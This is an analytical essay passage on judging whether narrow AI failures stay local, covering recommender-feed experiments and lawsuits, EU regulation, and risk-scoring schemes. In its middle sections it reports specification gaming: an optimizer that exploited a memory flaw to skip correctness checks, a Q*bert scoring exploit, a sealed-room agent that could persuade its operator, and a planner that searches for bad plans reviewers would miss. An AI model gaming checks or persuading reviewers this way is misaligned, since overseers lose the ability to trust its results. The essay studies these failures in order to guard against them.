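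A related experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users. The change had no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party and belief in false claims. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* notes that political misinformation is a tiny part of what circulates on social media, and that a 2016 survey that followed the same people over time found no clear relation between using Facebook and holding false political beliefs.

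These results are strong evidence against the idea that changing the feed during a campaign would quickly calm people down. They don't show that the feed never had an effect, because the participants had already been using it. Similarly, if smokers quit for three months and their lungs looked the same, that wouldn't show that smoking had done no damage.

In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues paid 4,965 American X users to use either the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks, and tested the effect of switching in both directions. About three-quarters of the users had started on the ranked feed. The table gives the effect of each switch, in standard deviations (SD), compared with similar users who stayed on their original feed.

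| Outcome | Ranked feed switched on | Ranked feed switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and dislike of the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low wellbeing | +0.03 (not significant) | +0.01 (not significant) |

Switching the ranking on moved opinions to the right, but switching it off did not move them back. The researchers' explanation is that the ranked feed showed fewer posts from news organisations and more from political activists, which led some users to follow conservative activists. People who switched the ranking off kept following the accounts they had already chosen and so still saw posts from them.

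Whether a move to the right is harmful depends on one's politics, and another ranking might move people to the left. The result matters here because changing the setting back, which takes one click, does not undo the shift in a user's views. An assessor who looked only at the software would miss this and call the action fully reversible.

This finding has limitations. People who had chosen the chronological feed differed from those who had kept the default, and although the researchers adjusted for age, education and similar traits, they could not rule out differences in personality. The estimated effect of switching on the algorithmic feed also rests on only about 1,200 people, on one platform in one summer. It is also unknown which part of the program causes the effect. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) lists several studies that found X's ranking favoured right-leaning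 or unreliable content, some from before Twitter published its code, but notes that they examined only the program's results, not its components.

### Mental health

Most of the evidence on mental health concerns social media as a whole. The best experiments pay some people to deactivate their accounts. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* describes one such experiment during the 2022 French presidential election and combines its results with those of earlier ones. On average, leaving Facebook raised people's wellbeing by 0.05 standard deviations, a small but statistically significant effect. People who left also knew less about the news.

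An average improvement of 0.05 standard deviations could mean that everyone felt very slightly better, or that one person in 20 improved by a full standard deviation, a large change, and the others not at all. A warning or a time limit for the people at risk would help only in the second case.

Deactivation removes friends' messages, photographs and event invitations as well as the recommender, so it cannot show which of them caused the harm. Gauthier and colleagues changed only the feed and found no significant effect on wellbeing. An older natural experiment also suggests that the recommender is not the whole explanation. Facebook reached American colleges one after another from 2004, before it had a ranked feed, and in 2022 the economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin found that students' mental health worsened slightly after it arrived. Their evidence pointed to students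 comparing themselves unfavourably with others, which people can do in any feed that shows their friends' successes.

All these participants were adults, but most of the public argument is about teenagers, for whom researchers rely largely on correlations. In 2019, the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in adolescents' wellbeing. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist who thinks social media has seriously harmed children, objects that such figures combine social media with television and games, and girls with boys, which hides a stronger link for girls who use social media heavily. His critics answer that even a strong link would not prove harm, because unhappiness may lead teenagers to use social media more.

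Haidt also argues that the harm falls on groups. If all of a girl's friends organize their social lives on Instagram, quitting by herself may make her lonelier, even if the whole group would be happier without it. In that case, an experiment that takes individual teenagers off Instagram while their friends stay on will underestimate the harm. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning whole schools to go without it.

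### Verdicts and regulators

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury decided the first of more than 1,500 similar lawsuits in favour of a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley. The jury found that Meta and Google had designed their platforms negligently, knew that the design was dangerous, failed to warn of the danger and caused Kaley substantial harm (Duffy, *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial*, 2026). The total award was $6 million, half of it punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70 per cent (KIOS, *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial*, 2026). The judge refused to overturn the verdict in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

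A civil jury decides whether one person's claim is more likely true than not, based on the evidence both sides present, so its verdict can't show how often such harm occurs among other users. This jury heard a good deal about what the companies knew. The Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026) describes internal Meta documents about attracting children, and reports that Kaley started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. Meta responded that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app".

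The verdict also doesn't separate the recommender from the rest of the product. In her claim, Kaley named recommendation algorithms, but her lawyers also blamed endless scrolling, autoplaying videos and beauty filters, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How the landmark verdict against Meta and YouTube could hit their businesses* (2026). Endless scrolling requires no AI. The day before the verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million over a different problem, its failure to protect young users from sexual predators.

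European law is meant to address such harm before anyone sues. The Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the European Union to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including risks to elections, children and mental health. They must also offer a feed that does not rely on a profile of the user. In 2024, the European Commission opened proceedings against Meta over whether Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive behaviour in children. TikTok promised to withdraw from the EU a scheme that rewarded people for watching videos, and the Commission made that promise binding in August 2024. This settled the TikTok case without a finding of harm, and opening the Meta case was not such a finding either. The law allows the Commission to act on a risk without scientific proof of harm, which is reasonable if proof would take ten years.

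### Whether the technology or the business is to blame

Some people think recommenders refute the idea that narrow AI is easy to contain. The programs do one task and are far less capable than current general-purpose systems, yet society has spent more than a decade arguing about their effects without controlling them. Aguirre favours narrow systems, but in "Engineering the future", a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep The Future Human*, he lists attention capture and manipulation among the significant threats from the AI he would permit. He expects addictive feeds to develop into AI-generated content that companies tailor to one person, and writes that the failure to control these dynamics so far "does not bode well". He still concludes that such tools are probably manageable if people have the will and can coordinate.

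Others would blame the business. A company that sells advertising earns more when people stay longer, and it would try to keep them with or without AI, as tabloid newspapers and television channels did. On this view, the recommender is a tool that serves its owner's goals, and the remedy is to change those goals. The money makes this difficult. Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion, the Los Angeles Times reports, so its $4.2 million share of the Los Angeles award equals about 11 minutes of revenue. If all 1,500 similar cases ended with the same award, the total would be $9 billion, a significant sum even for Meta.

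The experiments favour the business explanation in one respect, which is that a feed is easy to change. Piccardi and colleagues did it from outside with a browser extension, and the company that owns a recommender could do it far more easily by altering a few weights. No recommender has resisted its owner's attempt to change it or switch it off. The change might not cost the company much, since the researchers found no significant effect on time spent, posts or shares. But their experiment was too small to rule out a modest drop, which would cost a platform with billions of users a lot of money.

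Recommenders are good evidence that an owner's control over narrow AI is not enough to prevent harm, though not that narrow AI escapes human control. Attributing the harm to business incentives doesn't make narrowness more reassuring, because most widely used AI systems will belong to companies that profit from their use, and a developer cannot separate a system's effects from the objective it was built to pursue. A grid controller whose owner rewarded it only for low costs would be dangerous for a similar reason.

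### Measuring the total

The largest harm from a single incident is the wrong measure for a system that does its harm without incidents. Regulators of air pollution face the same problem, and they limit how much a factory may emit in a year as well as preparing for explosions. A rough equivalent for software would be

total harm = number of users × exposure per user × harm per unit of exposure

Under the formula, risk depends partly on the number of users. At one serious harm per 100,000 users a year, an app with 30,000 users would harm about one person every three years, while the same software with 3 billion users would harm 30,000 people every year. A regulator could sensibly leave the small app alone and examine the large one closely, which is the approach behind the European threshold of 45 million users.

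Exposure is fairly easy to measure, but averages can mislead. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, participants had X open for an average of 44 minutes a day, but half had it open for 19 minutes or less. If harm rises steeply with use, most of it will fall on the heaviest users. Exposure is also different from engagement. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated a switch to a chronological feed and found that it increased engagement in about a third of the months. The simulations suggest that a one-month test could give the wrong answer.

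The harm per unit of exposure is the hard part to estimate. A company could do it by permanently assigning a small random group of users to a different feed and regularly surveying both that group and other users about their sleep, mood and other important outcomes. Platforms already run such comparisons to find out which feed keeps people on the platform longest, so the main changes would be what they measured and who saw the results.

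How well this works depends on the type of harm. A study needs about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change of 0.05 SD in average wellbeing. Rare harms are far harder to detect. Suppose that 100 in every 100,000 users have a serious breakdown each year for other reasons, and the feed causes one more. To have the same chance of detecting that increase, a study would need about 157 million people in each group. No university could run it, and even a company with 3 billion users would have to enrol about a tenth of them. For harms this rare, investigators would need to look for earlier and more common signs, such as lost sleep, or study the people most at risk.

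The monitoring would also have to start some new accounts on the alternative feed and keep them there. If Gauthier and colleagues are right that the first exposure has lasting effects, a group that leaves the ranked feed after five years will look much like everyone else, and the company could truthfully report that it found no difference.

Even then, both groups would be reading posts by people who had learned which posts the ranking promotes. Milli and colleagues point out that a ranking can change what people write, and so change the chronological feed too. If anger gets attention, politicians and journalists will write angrier posts for everyone, and a comparison between individual users will miss this effect. To measure it, the company would have to change the feed for a whole region or country at once and compare it with others. That would give far fewer cases to compare and require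 the consent, or at least the tolerance, of very many people.

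## Whether superhuman skill widens a narrow domain

A recommender can only put posts in order, but the order it chooses may make readers dislike their political opponents. A system's *listed action space* is the set of moves its designers gave it, and its *effective action space* is all the outcomes it can bring about through those moves. A Go program has 362 listed actions, counting the pass. A controller that can open or close 40 transmission lines can put them in 2⁴⁰ arrangements, or about a trillion. Each arrangement also changes voltages, wears out switches and affects the price of electricity, whether or not the designers considered these effects.

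An assessor who looks only at the list may underestimate what a system can do, and there is an argument that this mistake becomes more serious as the system improves. The argument is that a system's outputs have effects its designers did not model, and a stronger optimizer finds rarer effects, some of which raise the score it is optimizing. On this argument, a more skilful system will reach outcomes its designers did not account for, even if its task stays the same.

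If the argument is right, it is a problem for people who rely on narrowness, such as Aguirre, who expects a narrow system to be surprising only in its results. A system that went outside its designers' list whenever that helped would not be narrow in his sense, even if its task description were short.

### What more searching can find

Outputs clearly have unmodelled effects, but most of them are trivial. Every computer gives off heat and draws power, and every message changes what somebody knows.

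The claim that stronger optimizers find rarer effects is true under a condition. Suppose that a fraction p of all possible strategies make use of some unlisted effect, and that an optimizer tries n strategies at random. Then

probability of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is one in a million, an optimizer that tries 1,000 strategies has a 0.1 per cent chance of finding one. With a million tries the chance is 63 per cent, and with ten million it is almost certain to find one. If p is zero, the chance is zero however many strategies it tries. Real optimizers build on partial successes instead of guessing at random, so they may succeed much sooner, or may settle on an ordinary strategy and stop searching. Whether there is such a strategy to find depends on what the system is connected to.

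The unlisted effect also has to raise the score. Training keeps the strategies that score well, so the optimizer may find an effect that doesn't change the score by chance, but training won't favor strategies that produce it.

Strictly speaking, skill does not widen a domain. The effective action space already includes everything that any sequence of outputs could cause, so the largest possible harm does not depend on skill. Skill can, however, make the system more likely to reach a part of the domain that its designers overlooked.

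### A circuit that picked up radio signals

The best-known example comes from electronics. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), Bird and Layzell describe an attempt to produce an oscillator, a circuit whose output swings back and forth at a steady rate. The target was 25,000 swings a second, without the capacitors that engineers normally use to set the timing. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the best designs, recombines them and makes random changes, connected ten transistors through a board of programmable switches. A computer set up each design in real hardware, measured its output and gave it a score:

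score = a + k × (lowest frequency / highest frequency) × (target − distance from target)

Here *a* is the strength of the output, k is a constant, and the frequencies come from 20 readings over two thousandths of a second. The second part of the formula rewarded a steady frequency close to the target, and counted only above 60 swings a second. A stronger output earned points even if it was noise. Layzell had found that transistors hardly ever start to oscillate by chance, so the algorithm needed an easier first step.

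Half of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1 per cent of the target. But when the researchers examined the circuits with an oscilloscope, some that had scored well did not oscillate stably. They had apparently amplified radio signals from nearby computers, which were steady enough during the brief measurement to earn a good score. The algorithm had built a radio receiver from parts that were there for other purposes, with metal tracks on the circuit board acting as an aerial.

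Other circuits also depended on their surroundings. Some worked only while the oscilloscope was plugged in, because current flowed through it. Some oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

Skill had little to do with this result, since the algorithm was simple and had no model of radio waves. The outcome was possible because real transistors and metal tracks respond to radio signals, and the scoring formula favored it by rewarding strong signals and measuring them only briefly. A longer measurement might have removed much of the advantage. The experiment therefore shows that an optimizer can go outside its designers' list, but not that a better optimizer would do so more often.

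It also suggests how designers can narrow the gap. Bird and Layzell point out that conventional engineering limits unforeseen side effects by giving each part a fixed role and insulating subsystems from each other. They dropped these restrictions to see what evolution would produce. An engineer who kept the restrictions would get fewer surprises but also fewer original designs.

### A scoring fault in Q*bert

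Software can offer the same kind of opening. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained neural networks to play eight Atari video games with a very basic method from the 1970s. In each round, the method made 798 copies of a network, each with small random changes to its 1.7 million parameters, played a game with each copy, and combined the 50 best into the next network.

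One of the games was Q*bert, in which the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colours. In one of three training runs, the method produced a network that finished the first level and then hopped around, apparently at random. The game did not move on to the next level, but the network's score kept rising rapidly. It averaged 263,242 points over 30 test games, while the networks from the other two runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137.

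The high average came from only eight of the 30 games, which must have earned close to a million points each. In the other 22, the same network started from slightly different conditions and scored low. It could not exploit the fault reliably, so it is hard to call this superhuman skill. For comparison, Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested a more elaborate training method, which never averaged more than 12,775 points on Q*bert.

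The fault was in the game's own program, and the method probably found it because it searched so much. At 798 games a round, 1,000 rounds is about 800,000 games. This supports the claim that more searching finds rarer effects, but searching is only one part of skill. The network also affected nothing outside the game. It made legal joystick movements, which changed a score that such movements could always change.

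### A check that faster programs could avoid

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a much more capable optimizer, a system that rewrote programs for graphics chips to make them run faster. It combined an evolutionary search with language models that wrote the code. After outside programmers tested some of the results, the company acknowledged that the search had found a flaw in how the testing software used memory. The flaw let some programs avoid the check that their answers were correct, so their reported speeds were little evidence of real improvement.

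Skill probably mattered more here than in the earlier cases. Random changes to a program usually break it, but the language models could write working code, so the search had far more working programs to choose from. The testing software still had to contain the flaw and give a good score to programs that exploited it. The case is also only partly about narrow AI, because the language models were general-purpose even though the job was narrow. The test agents that reached outside systems in 2026, in incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, were also general-purpose, so those incidents provide little evidence about narrow systems.

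Each of the three optimizers kept whatever scored well, which required no intent, and the score did not measure quite what its designers wanted. An alarm for implausibly high scores would have caught the Q*bert network, because 100,000 points is far more than any other run achieved. It would probably have missed the radio circuits, since their scores looked like those of good oscillators. The researchers discovered that problem by measuring the circuits' output with an instrument not used in the scoring.

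### Why a Go program stays on the board

The strongest reply to the argument is that some narrow systems have no way to learn about effects outside their task. One example is a Go program that has trained only by playing against itself on simulated boards. Some pattern of stones might unsettle a nervous human opponent, and some sequence of moves might overheat the computer. Training cannot favour either effect, because the program never plays a human in training and overheating the computer doesn't win games. The program also has no information about these effects, because its only input is the position of the stones.

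More skill does not change this. A program a hundred times better at Go predicts more accurately which positions win, but it still has no model of how nervous its opponents are and gains nothing from upsetting them. It might unsettle people by accident, as any strong player can, but it would not choose its moves for that purpose.

Bird and Layzell's argument about simulation supports this reply. They wanted devices that develop new senses, and they argued that a simulation practically cannot produce such a device. The experimenter has to write down how the device and its surroundings can interact, and leaves out whatever seems irrelevant, so a simulated circuit cannot discover radio signals unless somebody has simulated them. This was a serious limitation for their purposes, but it helps someone who wants a system to stay within its task.

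The protection depends on the simulator, which is a program and may have faults. In the 1990s, a class at the University of Texas held a contest between programs that played a version of noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. One student's program had evolved to play extremely distant squares. Its opponents tried to expand their model of the board to include the new square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a loss. So a program can win a simulated game by affecting something outside the game. Such a fault is much less likely in Go, because the board has only 361 points and the rules fit in a short program that developers can test thoroughly. A simulator of a power grid is far larger, and nobody can test every situation it might represent.

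The reply also fails if the developer starts training the program on real-world outcomes. Suppose a company sells a Go app and trains it to maximize the time customers spend playing. The program still has the same 362 moves, but its score now depends on how customers feel. It might learn to lose narrowly to a discouraged player, or to let people win just often enough to keep them playing late into the night. It could do this even while getting worse at Go, because its influence on customers' lives comes from the new training signal and not from its skill.

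### Paths from an action to a score

In 2021, Tom Everitt of DeepMind and several colleagues published a way to analyse such cases with *causal influence diagrams*. An analyst draws the system's decision, the things the decision might affect and the score, then adds an arrow wherever one influences another. A system has an *instrumental control incentive* over something if controlling it would be a useful way to improve the system's score. Everitt and his colleagues proved that a system making a single decision can have this incentive only if the arrows lead from the decision to that thing and from there to the score.

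For the Go app, the path is

move → customer's mood → time spent playing

In self-play, the path to the score is

move → position of the stones → win or loss

A customer's mood is not on the second path, so the program has no incentive to control it, no matter how strong it is.

One of their examples is a system that recommends posts. If its score is the number of clicks, there is a path from the posts through the user's opinions to the score, because a user whose opinions have changed may click more. A developer could instead score the posts by the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. Later changes in those opinions then don't affect the score, so the incentive to cause them disappears. The posts can still change people's opinions, so removing an incentive stops a system from pursuing an effect but not from causing it by accident.

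The method also depends on someone drawing every arrow that matters, because an analyst can use it to trace the consequences of known connections but not to discover unknown ones. A diagram of the oscillator experiment would probably have left out the computers in the room and so missed the path from radio signals to the score.

### The agent in a sealed room

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) apply similar reasoning to the hardest case, an agent with general intelligence. They worry that an agent trained to maximize reward would eventually try to seize control of its reward and gain anything else that might help, including power over people. Their design is meant to remove the agent's reason to do this.

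The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a response and a reward between 0 and 1. The work is divided into episodes, and the agent chooses its text only to maximize the reward in the current episode. If the operator opens the door to leave, the episode ends. The agent's text can therefore affect the outside world only after the operator has given the episode's last reward, so nothing that happens outside can change that episode's rewards.

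Cohen and colleagues argue that this would hold even if the agent knew everything, including how to take over the world, because doing so would not earn it more reward in that episode. If they are right, great skill and broad knowledge are not enough to make an agent act beyond its task. It also needs a training signal that makes doing so more rewarding.

The proof holds only in the limit, after the agent has learned from enough episodes. Before that, the agent might mistakenly believe that outside events affect its reward. For this early period, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later version of the work, offers only an informal argument that the agent would soon learn from experience that rewards stop when the door opens. The algorithm is also far from practical, because the agent has to consider a range of possible worlds broad enough to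 include the real one. And the room must let no information out while the door is closed, even by unexpected routes like the one in the oscillator experiment.

The operator is another gap in the design. A person has to be in the room because no program can yet score some tasks, such as constructing a good argument. Cohen and colleagues state that the operator is not there for safety. But the agent's reward then depends on what the operator believes about its text. This gives the agent a reason to convince the operator that an answer is good, whether or not it is, and the operator will still believe it after leaving the room.

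Few developers would accept such a room anyway, because connections often improve a system. A grid controller may improve by also reading weather forecasts, fuel prices and maintenance reports. Aguirre warns that pushing very hard on any one of autonomy, generality or intelligence tends to increase the other two. As a possible remedy for very capable general systems, he suggests training them to be "myopic", with a deliberately limited ability to plan. Where his warning applies, pursuing superhuman skill does widen the domain, but through inputs and connections that developers add and an assessor can list.

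### Advice that nobody can check

A system that only gives advice can still influence anything its users can do. Users can refuse bad suggestions if they can follow the system's reasoning, but they may be unable to tell which suggestions are bad if the system is much more skilled than they are.

Suppose an AI system plans where a country should build power lines over the next 20 years. Its previous plans have saved money, but its new one routes most of a large city's supply through a single substation, and the engineers can't see why. The plan may have an advantage they missed, or it may give too little weight to a rare kind of failure. The engineers could be attentive, well trained and free to object, and still be unable to find such a mistake. This differs from ordinary automation bias, in which people check too little.

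Aguirre considers it "disingenuous" to call a superhuman AI's output advice when the AI is far more powerful than the leaders it tells what to do. The leaders can't really understand the basis of its decision, and an explanation would not solve the problem, because the AI might have given an equally convincing explanation for a different decision. Aguirre is not writing about narrow systems, but his reasoning depends on the gap in ability between adviser and user, and such a gap can exist within one task.

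For narrow systems, people can often check the result without understanding how the system reached it. A Go player who is puzzled by a program's move can play out the game and see who wins. A laboratory can compare a predicted protein shape with the real one. This works when results arrive quickly, people can repeat the test, and a failure during testing does little harm. The power line plan meets none of these conditions, since the country will build the lines once and may wait decades for an event that exposes a flaw. Engineers can test the plan in a simulator, but only against the failures that the simulator represents.

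The training signal also matters, because a planner gains from persuading engineers if its score depends on their approval, but not if its score comes from simulated costs. Suppose reviewers mistakenly approve one bad plan in 100. If the planner tests 500 bad plans against a model of the reviewers' past decisions, and the mistakes are independent, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one will pass, and the planner can submit that one. Reviewers who stop 99 per cent of bad plans in an ordinary test may therefore give little protection against a system that searches for the plans they would miss. The system wouldn't need a concept of deception to do this, just as the genetic algorithm didn't need a concept of radio.

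### What a human adversary would miss

The adversary test relies partly on what a hostile person would think of doing. A superhuman system might do something else, so only the physical limits in the estimate are sure to hold.

If asked whether the ten-transistor board could receive radio signals, an engineer might reasonably have said no, because it had no aerial. That answer relies on a list of parts and their usual functions, and it would have been wrong. The engineer could safely have said that the board cannot give out more energy than its power supply and surroundings put in.

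Many safety claims rest partly on physical limits and partly on assumptions about how the system will behave. An insulin pump that holds 300 units cannot deliver more than that, whatever software controls it. The claim that a patient would notice a dangerous dose in time is much weaker, because it depends on how the doses are spread out. A program might, through great skill or very bad luck, produce a pattern of small doses that causes no clear symptoms until it is too late.

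Physical limits are least useful for systems that output information, because a message that persuades an operator to open the wrong valve takes no more energy than a harmless one. Designers can still restrict what such a system can express. When a planner can write anything, the worst outcome depends on what its readers can be persuaded to do, and nobody knows how to put a firm limit on that. Engineers could instead have the planner choose among three plans they have already examined and found tolerable, so that the most harm it could do is to pick the worst one. This limit holds however skilful the planner is, provided that the engineers were right about all three plans and that nobody learns anything from the planner except its choice.

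## Applying the criteria together

No single criterion is enough to judge whether a narrow system's failures will stay local. Protective relays act quickly and without approval, yet they make power grids safer. Advice that engineers have hours to review can still lead to a blackout. An assessor therefore has to consider several criteria together, and how they are combined can matter as much as the scores.

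### Williams and Yampolskiy's scoring scheme

Williams and Yampolskiy's adversary test is one step in a longer scheme for assessing an AI system before it fails. The assessor lists the system's targets and records the four factors that determine whether people can intervene in time: delay, observability, attention and correctability. For each target, the assessor also estimates the maximum damage and assigns two ratings.

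One rating, the "system accident risk", depends on coupling and complexity in roughly Perrow's sense. Williams and Yampolskiy use only three grades of coupling because they think finer ones would probably be arbitrary.

| Coupling | Linear interactions | Moderate | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Medium risk | High risk | Catastrophic risk |
| Medium | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
| Low | Low risk | Low risk | Medium risk |

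The other rating estimates how much damage an accident would do and who would suffer it. It depends on the energy in the system and on the *knowledge gap*, the difference between how widely people use a technology and how well they understand it. Low-energy systems, such as household appliances, normally get a rating of low damage, limited to staff and users. Medium- and high-energy systems get a rating of medium or high damage that extends to bystanders. A large knowledge gap raises the damage rating by one grade and adds future generations to those who could be harmed. The division between users and bystanders roughly matches the one between local failures and those that spread.

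Finally, the assessor rates the AI itself from 0 to 3 on its autonomy, the complexity of its goals, its potential to escape confinement and how human it seems. If any rating reaches 2, Williams and Yampolskiy recommend security measures that treat the AI as a weak human adversary. If any reaches 3, they recommend cutting the AI off from networks and consulting AI safety experts.

### Scoring a vacuum cleaner

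For the Roomba, Williams and Yampolskiy consider two targets, the robot's movement around the home and the parts of the floor it cleans. They describe a short delay, give the robot the top score for correctability, and expect its owner to check it only every few weeks. They give it 3 out of 5 for observability, although they also call it poorly observable because the owner can't tell where it will go next.

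They put the maximum damage from the robot's movement at $200, which the accident with the sleeper's hair later showed was too low. Coupling is medium because small changes in the room can alter the robot's path, and complexity is moderate because the owner may not understand how it gets trapped, so the table gives a medium accident risk. The damage rating is low because energy and the knowledge gap are both low. A dirty floor is only an inconvenience, and they rate the AI itself at level 0 throughout.

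When accident risk is medium, Williams and Yampolskiy recommend reducing complexity around the AI and adding central control. For the Roomba, this means the map and controls that some models offer over Wi-Fi. But in their summary of Perrow, they also write that centralisation reduces complexity and increases coupling. If central control moved the Roomba from medium coupling and moderate complexity to high coupling and linear interactions, its accident risk would still be medium.

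The ratings look stranger next to two of their other cases. HAL 9000 is the computer that runs a spaceship in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and Tay was a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users manipulated into producing hate speech in 2016.

| Target | Maximum damage | System accident risk | Damage rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roomba's movement | $200 | Medium | Low |
| HAL's control of navigation | $10 billion and four lives | Low | Medium |
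| HAL's control of life support | $10 billion and four lives | High | Low |
| Tay's tweets | Loss of reputation | Catastrophic | Low |

HAL's navigation gets a lower accident risk rating than a vacuum cleaner because the spaceship's manoeuvres take a long time and the crew plans them well in advance. Its life support gets a low damage rating because it uses little energy. Energy is a reasonable guide to the damage from an explosion, but not to the damage from cutting off someone's air or sending a bank's money to the wrong place.

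HAL wouldn't pass under the scheme. Williams and Yampolskiy don't merge the columns into a verdict, and they call for human oversight and safeguards that don't use AI whenever the maximum damage is high. But a busy regulator might read only one column, or average them all, and miss the four lives.

### Adding scores, requiring every pass, or testing in order

Suppose an assessor scores two systems from 0 (no concern) to 3 (severe) on each of five criteria. One is a Go program that trained by playing itself. The other recommends how far to open a dam's floodgates. An engineer approves each change after reading the water level independently, and the water takes two hours to reach the town below, but a wrong opening could drown people there.

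| | Largest harm | Spread | Authority | Speed | Reversibility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go program | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Floodgate program | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 8 |

If the assessor adds the scores, the Go program looks more dangerous than the floodgate program. The Go program acts immediately and on its own, and a lost game can't be undone, but none of this matters because so little is at stake. The floodgate program could drown a town, but that adds only three points to its total, and low scores on the other criteria offset them.

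Weights can correct this only by changing the method from adding scores to ranking systems by their largest harm, with the other criteria used to break ties. If the largest harm counts 13 times as much as each other criterion, one extra point of harm outweighs the worst possible scores on the other four, which add up to 12. Multiplying the scores doesn't work either. The Go program gets zero because it is harmless, and the floodgate program also gets zero because it has no authority to act.

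Another method is to require a system to pass every criterion, for example by scoring 1 or less on each. This catches the floodgate program, but it also rejects the Go program, which fails three criteria, and would reject protective relays.

A better method is to test the criteria in order:

1. Find the physical limit on the harm, without relying on any safeguard that might fail. If the people who would suffer the harm could easily bear it, approve the system.
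2. If not, ask whether a failure could spread beyond the site, the operator and the users. If physical separation prevents this, failures are local and ordinary product and workplace safety rules can deal with them.
3. If a failure could spread, ask whether a person or an independent device could stop it in time, or whether people could restore what it damaged. If neither is possible, the designers must reduce the system's authority or separate it from other systems, then start again.

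The Go program passes at the first step. The floodgate program reaches the third step, where the two hours count in its favour only if people can close the gates and move everyone out of danger in that time.

The physical limit comes first because it holds however the software behaves. The later answers depend more on probabilities and people, such as whether an engineer is paying attention when the mistake happens. At every step, the assessor has to count all copies and all users together, because otherwise a recommender would pass at the first step.

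### Six systems compared

The scores in this table are illustrative. The warehouse router directs robots behind a fence, the forecaster predicts demand for staff who decide which power stations to run, and the grid controller switches lines without approval. The fraud filter blocks suspicious payments at one large bank.

| System | Largest harm | Spread | Authority | Speed | Reversibility | Total |
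|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go program | 0: a lost game | 0: nothing depends on the result | 3: makes every move alone | 3: a move counts at once | 3: a lost game stays lost | 9 |
| Warehouse router | 2: a death or the loss of the building | 1: other sites can take over most orders | 2: acts alone, but separate stops limit it | 2: collisions take seconds, but robots can wait safely | 2: the owner can replace goods but not workers | 9 |
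| Grid forecaster | 3: a blackout, if too few stations are running | 3: the whole connected grid | 1: staff decide, but may follow it too readily | 1: staff have hours to check | 2: power returns, but some losses are permanent | 10 |
| Grid controller | 3: a blackout | 3: the whole connected grid | 3: switches lines alone | 3: a blackout can follow in seconds | 2: power returns, but some losses are permanent | 14 |
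| Fraud filter | 2: customers can't pay, or thieves empty accounts | 2: shops and other banks wait for money | 3: blocks payments alone | 1: most delays are bearable for hours | 1: staff can release payments, but stolen money may be gone | 9 |
| Recommender | 3: harm across billions of users | 2: may affect politics beyond its users | 2: ranks posts alone, but users can ignore them | 1: harm builds up over months | 2: the owner can change the ranking but not the opinions it shaped | 10 |

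The totals separate the grid controller from the other five systems but barely distinguish those five, which all score 9 or 10. Another assessor could reorder them by changing one or two scores by a point. Requiring a system to pass every criterion is no more useful, because all six fail.

The ordered test separates these systems better. The Go program passes at the first step, and the router passes at the second unless the warehouse stores something that could poison the neighbours. The router could still kill a worker, so it needs fences and emergency stops. The fraud filter reaches the third step and passes if the bank has enough staff to release payments on a day when the filter blocks every customer.

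Staff have hours to catch the forecaster's errors, but that time helps only if they have their own estimate of demand and check how much spare capacity the plan leaves. The recommender's harm is slow enough to stop, but people would probably not notice it without long-term comparisons between groups of users, so its approval should depend on that monitoring. The grid controller fails the criteria because a blackout could follow before anyone had time to respond. It could pass if separate equipment limited what it could switch, or if it controlled a part of the grid with no connection to the rest.

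### What European law already uses

The European Union's AI Act applies criteria that resemble the tests for largest harm and spread. It classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to be safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity. *Recital 55*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, explains that a failure could endanger people's lives "at large scale" and disrupt social and economic life.

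The duties for these systems do not yet apply, because an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). One reason for the postponement was a delay in the technical standards that developers can follow to show compliance. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one of these standards had come out by then.

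The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the critical infrastructure category narrowly. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the system must directly protect the infrastructure from physical harm, and its user must have official status as a "critical entity". The same software used by a company without that status falls outside the category, even if its failure would do as much damage.

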